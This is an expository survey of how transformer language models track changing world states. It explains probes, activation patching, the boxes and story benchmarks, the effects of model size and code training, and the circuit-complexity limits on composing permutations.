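# How Language Models' Internal Tracking of State Changes with Model Size and Specialisation

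## What it means for a language model to track state, and how researchers look inside

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Much of that text describes a situation that changes as it goes along: a recipe, a story, a game of chess, a computer program. A good continuation has to fit how things stand at the end, and the text may never spell that out. Researchers call the ability to get this right state tracking, or entity tracking when particular things are in question. They often test it with a tiny invented world like this one:

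> The book is in Box 1, the apple is in Box 2, the key is in Box 3. Put the bell into Box 1. Remove the apple from Box 2. Move the book in Box 1 to Box 2. Box 2 contains the

The correct next word is "book". No single sentence gives the full contents of Box 2, so finding the answer requires combining the first sentence (Box 2 held only the apple) with the removal and the move.

The *world state* is the set of facts that hold at a given point in the text, here the contents of all three boxes. An *operation* is a sentence, or a line in a program, that changes the world state. *Binding* means associating an entity with an attribute before anything changes, such as the apple with Box 2 in the first sentence. *Entity tracking* means working out an entity's current state from those bindings and the operations that follow.

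| After | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first sentence | book | apple | key |
| the put | book, bell | apple | key |
| the remove | book, bell | empty | key |
| the move | bell | book | key |

If the text had ended with "Box 3 contains the", the question would have been trivial, because no operation involves Box 3 and copying "key" from the first sentence gives the right answer. The question about Box 2 is non-trivial because copying from the first sentence gives "apple", which is wrong.

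The example is a cut-down version of a task from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Each scenario in the paper has seven boxes and twelve operations, with a question about every box at the start and after each operation, making 91 questions. An operation changes at most two boxes, so most questions are about boxes that have changed little or not at all, and the overall score is a poor measure of state tracking. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024), Llama 7B, an early model from Meta, answered 98% of questions correctly when no operation had affected the box, but only 4% when at least one had. Both papers therefore report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the box. This grouping still includes some easy cases, because a box can change and then change back, so Kim and Schuster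 also separate out boxes whose final contents differ from their initial ones.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) argues that the task is more like solving a puzzle or executing a program than reading, and that poor scores may be due to its format. The study instead uses short stories and asks where an object ended up.

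### What happens inside a transformer

All the models at issue here are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. For OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, write the first half of a layer as

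h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

where x is the vector that enters the layer and RMSNorm rescales what attention produces before the addition. In the second half, a small feed-forward network adds its own output in the same way. The vector for one token after one layer is a *hidden state*. Since every layer adds to a running total, researchers also call it the residual stream at that point. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, index hidden states by position and layer; h(t, l) below means the hidden state of token t after layer l.

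Attention is the only step that passes information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token, each head computes which tokens to draw on and what information to take from them. These models learn by predicting the next token, so the design blocks attention to later tokens, which would reveal the answer.

The hidden states for "Put the bell into Box 1" therefore cannot depend on the question about Box 2, which comes later. Whatever the model stores in them has to be usable for any question that might follow.

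A model's depth also limits how it can track state. At layer l, the computation at one token can only use what was computed at other tokens by the end of layer l − 1. If an update needs the result of the one before it, it has to happen at a higher layer. A long chain of such updates can need more layers than the model has.

### Reading a state with a probe

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from hidden states. It is no part of the model, which stays fixed throughout. For the example, a probe for the book might choose among four classes: Box 1, Box 2, Box 3 and "in no box". It gives each class c a probability

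p(c | h) = exp(w(c) · h + b(c)) / Σₖ exp(w(k) · h + b(k))

Here h is the hidden state, w(c) is a list of weights as long as h, b(c) is a single number, and the sum runs over all classes k. The weighted sum scores each class, and the softmax function uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a model whose hidden states have 3,584 entries, the four-class probe has 14,340 numbers to fit. Researchers fit them on one set of texts and measure the probe's accuracy on another, usually with a separate probe for each layer.

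Accuracy means little without a baseline. Chance, or one over the number of classes, is a suitable baseline only when the classes are equally common, which they rarely are in this field. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train one probe for each of 100 possible objects, with eight classes (seven boxes and "not present"), so chance is about 12%. But about 90 of the 100 objects never appear in a typical text, so a probe that always outputs "not present" would be right about 90% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the mentioned objects alone.

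Even this can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose the probe has to predict whether each object is in Box 2 at the end of the example. Only one of the four objects mentioned, the book, is in that box, so a probe that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time. It therefore helps to measure recall, the share of objects in the box that the probe finds, and precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct.

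Stronger baselines imitate a plausible shortcut. One always answers with the initial state. Kim and Schuster's random baseline, which they apply to the models' written answers, picks up to three objects from those that occurred in the same clause as the box in question. For Box 2, it would choose only from "apple" and "book", and would be right far more often than a guess among all four objects. A probe may also learn the task by itself, with little help from the model. Control tasks, which train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, are meant to measure how much a probe can learn this way.

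Even a probe that passes all of these checks shows only that a linear classifier can extract the information. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies models predicting the output of short programs, distinguishes between an answer that an outside classifier can recover from a hidden state and one that the model's own remaining layers can decode.

### Testing use with activation patching

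Researchers test whether a hidden state affects the answer by changing the state and checking whether the answer changes. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs and copy some of the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes, from one run into the other.

Suppose the boxes text is the clean input. The corrupted input differs by one word, so that the last operation reads "Move the bell in Box 1 to Box 2" and the right answer changes from "book" to "bell". Researchers then run the model on the corrupted text but replace one hidden state, such as the one at the end of the move sentence after layer 10, with the same hidden state from the clean run. If the prediction shifts back towards "book", something in that hidden state matters for the answer.

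Li and colleagues measure the swing as a normalised logit difference. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. Then

NLD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

An NLD near 1 means the patch restored the clean answer, and an NLD near 0 means it had no effect. If LD were 4 on the clean text, −4 on the corrupted text and 2 after the patch, NLD would be 6/8, or 0.75. Repeating the patch for every token and layer shows where the decisive information is and when it moves. Li and colleagues mostly patch a whole prefix at once, meaning all tokens up to a given point at one layer. With finer patches, researchers can identify a *circuit*, a set of components (mostly attention heads) that together produce a behaviour.

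Patching detects a difference between two particular inputs, so the choice of the second input limits what it can find. Removal operations are especially hard to test this way. Tang and colleagues point out that a removal works through the absence of a signal, which patching was not designed to capture. They add that many altered texts would be invalid because they would describe removing an object that is not there.

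Researchers need to establish separately whether a model answers correctly, whether the state can be read from its hidden states, and whether the model uses that information. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A model can answer wrongly even when the state is readable, for instance because later layers overwrite it.

### Two strategies, and what each should leave behind

A model could reach the answer "book" in two broad ways. In *incremental tracking*, it updates a stored state after each operation, so it already represents the current contents of the boxes when the question arrives. In *query-time retrieval*, it stores the facts from each sentence separately, without combining them into a running state, and uses attention to gather the ones relevant to Box 2 once the question arrives.

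Both can give the same answer, but a probe should find different things in the hidden states leading up to it. In the wording used here, which follows Tang and colleagues, the box number comes at or near the end of every sentence. The hidden state at that number can therefore draw on the whole operation and everything before it, so it is a natural place to probe.

| Where the probe reads | Under incremental tracking | Under query-time retrieval |
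|---|---|---|
| "1", end of the put sentence | Box 1 holds the book and the bell | the bell goes into Box 1; no sign of the book |
| "2", end of the remove sentence | Box 2 is empty | the apple leaves Box 2; no sign of what remains |
| "2", end of the move sentence | Box 1 holds the bell, Box 2 the book | the book goes from Box 1 to Box 2; no sign of the bell |
| the final "the" | contents of all three boxes | contents of Box 2 only, in later layers |

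The first three rows describe a limited form of incremental tracking, in which each operation updates only the boxes it touches. A fuller form would carry the whole world state forward, so the key in Box 3 would also be readable at the end of the move sentence.

Under both strategies, a probe should be able to read the contents of Box 2 at the final "the", so success there does not favour either. Researchers can distinguish the strategies by probing for the contents of the other boxes and by probing at tokens before the question. Tang and colleagues therefore use three sets of probes. The first tests which of all the boxes each object is in, the second tests only whether it is in the queried box, and the third tests whether the text mentioned it at all. If the second and third succeed while the first fails, that suggests retrieval.

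The layers carry information as well. With step-by-step updating, later states should become readable at higher layers. In the idealised version that Li and colleagues write down, each further operation costs one more layer, so that with twelve operations a probe at the sixth layer would read half of the successive states correctly. (Networks can save depth by combining neighbouring operations in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which leaves a different pattern.)

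Under query-time retrieval, the model could work out the contents of Box 2 at the final token in two ways. It might step through the box's successive contents layer by layer (apple, then nothing, then book), in which case probes for the earlier contents should peak in earlier layers than probes for the final contents. Or it might combine all the relevant operations at once. A probe for the earlier contents then has no separate peak. It does somewhat worse than a probe for the final contents, around the same layers, and works only because the old and new contents partly overlap.

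A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the state might be stored at another token or in a form that no linear classifier can read. Tang and colleagues tried the other tokens of the question and the full stop before it, and got their best results at "the". This makes it less likely that the state is stored at another token, but it could still be in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

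### Comparing sizes and comparing training

Researchers can study whether any of this depends on a model's size by comparing models from the same family, which developers release in several sizes with a shared design. Size here means the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Three families come up often.

| Family | Parameters | Layers, in the same order | Training data in tokens |
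|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 6, 12, 24, 16, 24, 32, 32, 36 | about 300 billion at every size |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | 32, 40, 64 | 4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 24, 28, 36, 28, 48, 64, 80 | a dataset of 18 trillion |

The Pythia models come closest to differing only in size. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained all eight sizes on the same data in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints (copies from different moments in training) of each. But depth does not rise steadily with size. The 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model has only 16, though its hidden states are twice as wide. If updating a state requires layers, the smaller model has more of them available.

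Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family has a similar irregularity. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 36 layers for the 3B model but 28 for the 7B. In OLMo 2, the larger models were also trained on more data, and the 32B model uses a different form of attention, in which several heads share some of their computations. Drożdż and Heilbron found that the untuned 32B model did worse than the 13B on one of their tests, and they suspect changes in its training. A trend across a family can therefore result from size or from something else that changed with it.

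To isolate the effect of training on code, researchers use a *matched pair*: a general model and a specialised model of the same size and family. The specialised model usually starts from the general model's parameters. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's general Llama 2 models further on data that was 85% code, using 500 billion additional tokens for each of the 7B, 13B and 34B versions. In *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a similar process for six sizes from 0.5B to 32B, each trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens in a mixture of 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics.

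However, the models in a matched pair differ in more than their training on code. Code Llama also trained on much longer texts, and every size except the 34B learned to fill in a missing middle part of a file. A more basic difference is that the specialised model has had more training. A cleaner control would be the same general model trained on the same number of extra tokens of ordinary text, but neither of these releases includes one. Kim and colleagues call their pairs minimal but acknowledge that confounds remain, including the amount of additional data.

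The general Qwen2.5 models were also trained on code, using data from Qwen2.5-Coder's training set. A small gap between a general model and its Coder counterpart could therefore mean that code does little for state tracking, or that the general model already had most of the benefit.

Studying size and specialisation together is harder still. Code Llama 70B had 1 trillion tokens of code training, twice as many as the smaller versions. If the gap between Llama 2 and Code Llama is wider at 70B than at 7B, the cause could be model size or the extra 500 billion tokens. The Qwen pairs avoid this problem because every Coder size had the same amount of additional training.

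Comparisons across families are worse, because models released at different times also differ in whatever else developers changed in between. The Qwen2.5 dataset of 2024 is sixty times the size of the data the Pythia models processed in 2023. If a 7B code model from one year tracks state differently from a 13B general model from another, the cause could be size, depth, code, the amount of data or how well the developers filtered it.

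## What models answer: tests across sizes and amounts of code training

The idea that training on code helps a model track state began as a guess. One OpenAI model could do the boxes task and its predecessor couldn't, and training on code was one of the few publicly known differences between them.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

Kim and Schuster first gave the task to four models. GPT-3 davinci has 175 billion parameters and was trained mainly on text. The later GPT-3.5 text-davinci-003 was trained on both text and code, and then on human feedback. The other two were Google's Flan-T5 models, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples. An answer counted as correct only if it listed every object in the box and nothing else.

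Only text-davinci-003 consistently beat the random baseline on boxes whose final contents differed from the initial ones. Its accuracy fell with more operations, but after seven operations on the same box it still got the full contents right more than a quarter of the time. The Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the initial contents, as did GPT-3, though less consistently. GPT-3's accuracy dropped steeply even when operations had changed a box and then changed it back, where repeating the initial contents would have been correct.

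Kim and Schuster tested whether text-davinci-003 was just filling in a template from the worked examples. They used different objects and phrasing in the examples and the test, so that the two shared almost no words. Accuracy dropped a little once more than two operations had affected a box. A harder variant added operations that moved "the contents" of one box to another without listing them, so following the move required already knowing what the first box held. On this variant, the model's accuracy started above the baseline but fell rapidly towards it with more operations.

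GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 differ in their training on human feedback as well as on code, so Kim and Schuster compared six OpenAI models. The three trained on code all did better than the three that weren't. Two of the models not trained on code had extra training on human demonstrations, but they still did worse than the models trained on code. One of the models trained on code, code-davinci-002, did well without any human feedback.

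That is decent evidence against human feedback as the explanation, but weaker evidence for code, because OpenAI disclosed so little about these models. Even the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models were unknown, and anything else OpenAI changed between the two generations would fit the results equally well. Kim and Schuster openly speculated that code may give a stronger training signal for tracking than prose does, because writing correct code requires following the values of variables.

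They also showed that a small model can learn the task. After fine-tuning on box scenarios, T5-base, which was pretrained mainly on text, reached near-perfect accuracy on new ones. When they fine-tuned it only on scenarios with at most two operations, it still answered more than 45% of questions correctly on longer sequences. The same network starting from random parameters learned little more than to say that boxes were empty, so pretraining had helped.

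But accuracy fell substantially when the training and test wording differed, and it fell to the baseline when the training scenarios were also limited to two operations. Unlike GPT-style models, T5 has an encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions, so its hidden states for an operation can depend on the question that follows.

### Before and after code training

A year later, Kim and colleagues tested the guess about code on matched pairs of open models. They used the same seven boxes and two worked examples, with 1 to 12 operations, and asked each model to write out the contents of every box. Smaller models often broke the format or left boxes out, so the researchers constrained the output to the required format. Otherwise, a gap between small and large models could have reflected a difference in how well they followed instructions.

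| General model → code-specialised model | Effect on boxes that operations had affected |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Code Llama 7B | small gain, mostly at one operation; neither model beats the random baseline |
| Llama 2 13B → Code Llama 13B | consistent gain |
| Llama 2 70B → Code Llama 70B | consistent gain |
| DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek-Coder 7B | consistent gain |
| Gemma 8B → CodeGemma 8B | small gain at one and two operations; beyond two, neither model beats the random baseline |

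Kim and colleagues conclude that code training brings consistent improvements across model families and sizes. That seems too strong for the smallest Llama pair. If neither model beats a guesser on any box that has changed, the difference between them says little about tracking. (A model can score below the random baseline without being random itself: one that always copies the initial contents gets almost every changed box wrong, while a guesser sometimes gets lucky.)

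The best evidence that size matters is the contrast between the 7B and 13B Llama pairs. Both code models had 500 billion tokens of extra training, or about 71 tokens per parameter for the 7B model and 38 for the 13B. The larger model therefore had less code training relative to its size but still gained more. The step from 13B to 70B is harder to interpret because Code Llama 70B had twice as much code training.

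DeepSeek-Coder shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough. Kim and colleagues suggest that it gained more than Code Llama 7B because it had 2 trillion tokens of additional training, four times as many. This is plausible, but the two models come from different families, so other differences could also explain the larger gain.

None of these models performed the task reliably. On boxes affected by at least one operation, Code Llama 34B was right 45.5% of the time. The best model in the study, a 70B Code Llama with instruction tuning, reached 64.9%.

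To test whether other highly structured training data helps as code does, Kim and colleagues tried mathematics. Earlier work on attention circuits had reported better tracking in FLoat, a version of Llama 7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, but on a simplified task. On the full task, the fine-tuning raised the score from 4.3% to 5.9% on boxes that had changed and lowered it from 97.9% to 89.3% on boxes that hadn't. Mistral 7B mostly got worse after fine-tuning on mathematics. Llemma 34B, which is Code Llama 34B with further mathematical training, scored 47.9%, compared with Code Llama's 45.5%.

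This is a weak test of mathematics, though. The dataset for the Mistral model was only 1.5 gigabytes, which is tiny next to 500 billion tokens of code. DeepSeek-Math was trained on a more comparable amount, 120 billion tokens of mathematics, and performed about as well as DeepSeek-Coder, but it started from DeepSeek-Coder and so already had the code training. The results suggest that mathematics adds little once a model has had a lot of code, but they don't show what the same amount of mathematics would do for a model without the code training.

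### Short stories instead of boxes

Drożdż and Heilbron reached a very different conclusion about how large a model needs to be. In a typical story from their tests, Anna puts a postcard in a box and notices a scarf in a basket. She moves the scarf to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the box. The model is then asked where the postcard is. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places.

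The researchers tested models in two ways. In the explicit test, the model had to write the object's location as a single word. In the implicit test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to two continuations, one in which the character later picks up the object from the right place and one in which she picks it up from a wrong place. The model passed if it gave the right one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

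On the implicit test, accuracy in the Pythia family rose with every step in size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 1B model did better than the 410M model despite having fewer layers, so the number of layers doesn't seem to be the main limit for stories this short, though it could be for long chains of operations.

Drożdż and Heilbron report that models reach human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters. For the human baseline, they recruited 48 people to read stories from the first four levels. After they excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a test, 41 people remained for the explicit version, averaging 75.3%, and 43 for the implicit version, averaging 79.3%. Human accuracy fell as the stories became more complex, from 87.2% to 65.0% on the explicit test. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference.

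The "human-level" result comes from an uneven comparison. Participants had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, and they saw the question only after the story, whereas a transformer can attend to every earlier token while it answers. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and reported that they themselves had no trouble with the boxes when they could reread. However, the models were tested on a harder mix of stories than the people were, including a fifth level that no human saw. The result is a good reason to doubt that tracking needs billions of parameters, but it is less useful for comparing models with careful readers.

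The OLMo 2 models started higher, with the 1B version right 88.5% of the time on the implicit test. The drop in accuracy from simple to complex stories shrank from 18 points at 1B to 7 points at 13B. The 32B model did worse than the 13B. Drożdż and Heilbron exclude it as an outlier when they estimate the effect of size, so their estimate for this family is based on only three models.

The 32B model was also an outlier on the explicit test, but in the opposite direction. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer questions, it scored 93.5%, compared with 65.6% for the tuned 13B. Tuning raised explicit scores by up to 52.4 points across the family but did not improve implicit ones. The 1B model's implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. A small model that fails to write the right location may therefore still assign it a higher probability than a wrong one.

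The boxes task, which requires written answers, may underestimate small models in the same way. Results from Kim and colleagues offer some support for this, since tuning models for conversation helped the general models, and the smaller ones most. But the gains in the Llama 2 family were minor, so trouble expressing an answer can't account for most of the failures there.

### What makes the boxes harder

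Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that code training may matter for the program-like format of the boxes task and not for entity tracking itself. Their best evidence is Pythia 410M, which did well on stories even though its training data, about 300 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, contained far less code than Code Llama's or DeepSeek-Coder's. When they replaced the objects with invented words or absurd items such as a volcano, accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. So the models weren't relying on knowledge of where keys and letters usually go.

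However, besides differing in style, the stories require a model to say where an object is, whereas the boxes task requires it to say what a place contains. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is always the destination in the last event involving that object, so a model can copy the place from that event and ignore everything before it. In the boxes example from the start, "Where is the book?" would be just as easy, because the final sentence moves the book to Box 2. But listing the contents of Box 2 also requires using the first sentence and accounting for the removal of the apple.

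A second set of experiments suggests that this difference matters a lot. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested several models after 0 to 10 updates, with a solved example in each prompt. In the HandSwap task, three people repeatedly swap what they are holding, and the model has to say what one of them ends up with. In the Lights task, pressing a switch turns the lights in certain rooms on or off, regardless of their previous state. The last press that affects a room determines whether its lights are on, so Lights allows the same kind of shortcut as the stories. HandSwap doesn't, because the effect of each swap depends on who held what at that moment.

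The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt did not ask the model to explain its reasoning.

| Task and model | 1 update | 2 updates | 5 updates | 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandSwap: Llama 3 8B | 50 | 44 | 28 | 36 |
| HandSwap: Llama 3 70B | 100 | 58 | 32 | 24 |
| HandSwap: GPT-3.5 | 62 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| HandSwap: GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| HandSwap: most common answer | 41 | 41 | 37 | 43 |
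| Lights: Llama 3 8B | 96 | 70 | 68 | 66 |
| Lights: Llama 3 70B | 96 | 90 | 88 | 68 |
| Lights: GPT-3.5 | 67 | 46 | 42 | 45 |
| Lights: GPT-4o | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Lights: most common answer | 65 | 56 | 54 | 54 |

Each model's scores come from 50 scenarios, so a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and small differences could be due to chance. Some are much larger. After five updates, Llama 3 70B was right 88% of the time about the lights but did no better than guessing about the swaps. Both tasks use short, formulaic sentences rather than naturalistic stories, so program-like wording can't explain the gap between them.

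The two Llama models also let us compare sizes within one family. On HandSwap, the 70B model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the 8B model but could track only roughly one more swap. With a single swap, the 70B model was always right and the 8B model was right half the time. By five swaps, neither did better than guessing.

The number of possible states is a poor guide to difficulty by itself. In another task from Rezaee and colleagues, people standing in a line swap positions, and the model must say whether one person is to the left or right of another. Three people can stand in 6 orders and five people in 120, yet accuracy didn't fall when the line grew from three people to five. The researchers think this is because questions about a longer line more often concern two people whose relative position hasn't changed, which is the same problem as with the untouched boxes. When they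 restricted the questions to pairs whose order had changed, the test became harder, especially for models that could follow only a few swaps.

So the stories show that small models can track something without heavy code training, but it may be something much easier to track. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their results can't settle the question about code. Pythia and OLMo 2 both saw some code in pretraining, and the study includes no code-specialised models. A direct test would be to give the stories to matched pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. If code training helped only on the boxes, their suggestion would be much better supported. The stories would probably have to be harder, though, because Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were already close to perfect at every level.

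The same ceiling limits what these tests can show about newer models. GPT-4o, released in 2024, already scored near 100% on the ten-update tasks, and the 70B-class models had reached the ceiling on the stories. Finding differences between the strongest systems of 2026 would require longer sequences or more things to track.

### Mixing code into pretraining

Comparing matched pairs doesn't show whether a code model improved because of the code or the extra training. Training models from scratch on controlled data mixtures can avoid this problem. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) did this in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, training five 12-layer models of about 374 million parameters on each mixture, each with a different random seed.

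They used two designs. In the competitive one, every model sees 132 billion tokens, and the share of code, m, varies from 0 to 90%. More code means less ordinary text. In the additive one, the amount of text stays at 132 billion tokens and the researchers add code on top, so that

N(total) = N(text) / (1 − m)

At 50% code, the total is 264 billion tokens. For each additive mixture, they also trained a model on the same total number of tokens with no code, a control that Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder lack.

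Code helped with some tasks and hurt others. It made models better at translating English sentences into logical formulas. On the hardest test sentences, which put familiar phrases in new positions, the fitted trend rose about 15 percentage points from no code to all code in the competitive design. Code mostly didn't make the formulas better formed, so the models seem to have become better at working out who did what to whom. Multiple-choice arithmetic improved too, peaking at 40 to 50% code in the competitive design. But accuracy fell on turning active English sentences into passive ones and on general-knowledge questions. On the passive sentences, models trained with code did worse than the text-only controls even when they saw the full amount of text.

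This pattern fits Drożdż and Heilbron's suspicion fairly well, since code helped with formal output but not with ordinary English. The support is only indirect, because none of the tasks that Petty and colleagues discuss in detail tests entity tracking. The boxes task also doesn't fit neatly into their categories, since its operations resemble program steps but its answers are English sentences.

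Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, ran a larger set of experiments, with 64 training runs and models of 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with between 0 and 100% code. Average performance on natural-language reasoning benchmarks peaked at 25% code, a relative improvement of 3.4% over the model trained without code. It stayed about as high up to 75% code, then fell to 18.3% below the text-only model at 100% code. World knowledge declined as the share of code rose.

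The order of training also mattered. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens of mostly text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning, in relative terms, than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same ranking of training recipes at 2.8 billion parameters, which is mild evidence that the general benefits of code don't require a very large model. However, the reasoning benchmarks cover tasks such as question answering and sentence completion, and aren't designed to test changes of state.

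The "general" models are also trained on code. Their paper reports that code made up 4.5% of the training data for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. The Llama 2 pairs therefore compare models trained on some code with models trained on much more, and a general Llama 3 model is already partly specialised in code.

The missing experiment is to run tracking tests on models like these. The box task would probably be the wrong test, since even Llama 2 7B couldn't beat the random baseline and a much smaller model might fail whatever its training mixture. The story task would work better because Pythia models of similar size score well above chance on it, so it could show whether removing all code makes a difference.

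### Right answers by different routes

Some of the scores above also depend on how much a model writes before answering. Rezaee and colleagues repeated their tests with prompts that asked for reasoning first (chain of thought). On HandSwap with five swaps, Llama 3 70B's score rose from 32% to 82%, while the 8B model's rose only from 28% to 36%. The larger model's big advantage here was in using written intermediate steps.

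GPT-4o tended to write such steps without being asked. Rezaee and colleagues measured the correlation between response length and the number of updates, as a rough sign of step-by-step working. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the correlation was 0.85 for GPT-4o, 0.35 for Llama 3 70B and 0.01 for Llama 3 8B. Once a model has written "B now holds the apple", it can read that state back from its own text, so GPT-4o's near-perfect HandSwap scores are poor evidence about how much state it can keep in its hidden states alone. What a model writes can also matter. Kim and Schuster found that the GPT models they tested were more accurate when listing all the boxes than when asked about one at a time.

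Written reasoning sometimes reveals the method too. In one variant of the line task, people move left or right by a given number of steps instead of swapping places, and models did better on it than on swaps. Their responses often added up all of one person's moves, as in 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, without tracking the whole line after each move. This is query-time retrieval in written form. It works here because one person's moves don't depend on anyone else's, but it would fail on swaps.

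When a model answers immediately, that evidence is missing, and different methods can produce the same score. For example, Li and colleagues found that language models trained to compose permutations, which amounts to following a series of swaps, learned one of two mechanisms for the task.

Differences in scores are just as ambiguous. Kim and Schuster point out that the higher-scoring models in their study might be better at interpreting sentences in general, which would raise their tracking scores without their storing state differently. Code Llama 13B's advantage over Llama 2 13B could come from a new way of tracking boxes or from the same method working more reliably.

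## What transformers can compute, and what they learn when trained on state tracking

A transformer's ability to track a state incrementally depends on how many steps it can take in sequence. Each update that builds on a previous one needs a higher layer, so a model with 32 layers can make at most 32 such updates before it answers, however many operations the text contains. Making the layers wider adds parameters but does not raise this limit.

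A recurrent neural network doesn't have this limit. It reads one token at a time and combines each with a vector carried over from the previous token, so it performs more steps in sequence on a longer text. Transformers don't have this token-by-token chain, which is why they can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. How much its absence limits their state tracking depends on whether they can shorten a long series of updates.

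### Shuffling three cups

The standard test is permutation composition, a mathematical version of the shell game. Each operation rearranges a fixed set of objects, and the model has to output the final arrangement. S3 is the group of all six rearrangements of three objects, and S5 is the group of all 120 rearrangements of five. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) points out that three is the smallest number of objects for which the order of the operations matters. The HandSwap task is permutation composition in S3, written in English.

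Suppose cups A, B and C stand in that order, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 1 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 2. The order after each swap is BAC, BCA, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, ACB and CAB. Tracking the cups this way takes eight steps in sequence, because each arrangement depends on the previous one.

A faster method works out the combined effect of all four pairs of neighbouring swaps at the same time, then combines those results in pairs, and then combines the last two to cover the whole series. For example, the first two swaps together send the first cup to the end and move the others one place to the left, whatever order the cups were in before. This is a left rotation, and its reverse is a right rotation.

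| Level | Swaps combined | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | left, left, right, left |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | right, no change |
| 3 | 1–8 | right |

A right rotation turns ABC into CAB, so this method reaches the same answer in three levels instead of eight steps. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one level, so 1,000 swaps need ten. But most of the intermediate results describe what a group of swaps does, not where the cups are. The entry for swaps 5 to 8, for example, gives the combined effect of those four swaps, so a probe for the cups' positions at that point would not find them there.

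Part of the answer takes even less computation to find. An arrangement's parity is even if an even number of swaps from ABC produces it, and odd otherwise. ABC, BCA and CAB are even, while BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. Eight swaps must end in an even arrangement, so parity cuts the six possibilities to three, and a guess is right a third of the time instead of a sixth. Finding the parity only requires counting the swaps, and their order doesn't affect the count, so attention can gather it from the whole text at once. With five objects, parity is much less useful because it still leaves 60 possible arrangements.

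Parity is an example of what *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) calls tracking a coset, which means recording only which class of arrangements the current one belongs to. Another example is recording only where cup A is. After the fourth swap, this record would be the same for CAB as for BAC. A model could update the record one swap at a time, but it couldn't combine such records in a tree to get the answer, because the effect of swaps 5 to 8 on cup A depends on where A was after swap 4. Parity can be computed either way, since the parities of the two halves add up to the parity of the whole sequence.

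### The limit and its assumptions

The formal results concern Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, not circuits of attention heads. TC0 is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates may include majority gates, which make counting easy. In NC1, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate takes only a fixed number of inputs. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

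In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer can compute in one pass is in TC0. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), the proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations in S5 is NC1-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a transformer could solve it at a fixed depth, all of NC1 would be in TC0.

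If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compose S5 permutations correctly at every length. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, showed that the same limit applies to S4 and Mamba, two architectures whose recurrence is simple enough to compute in parallel.

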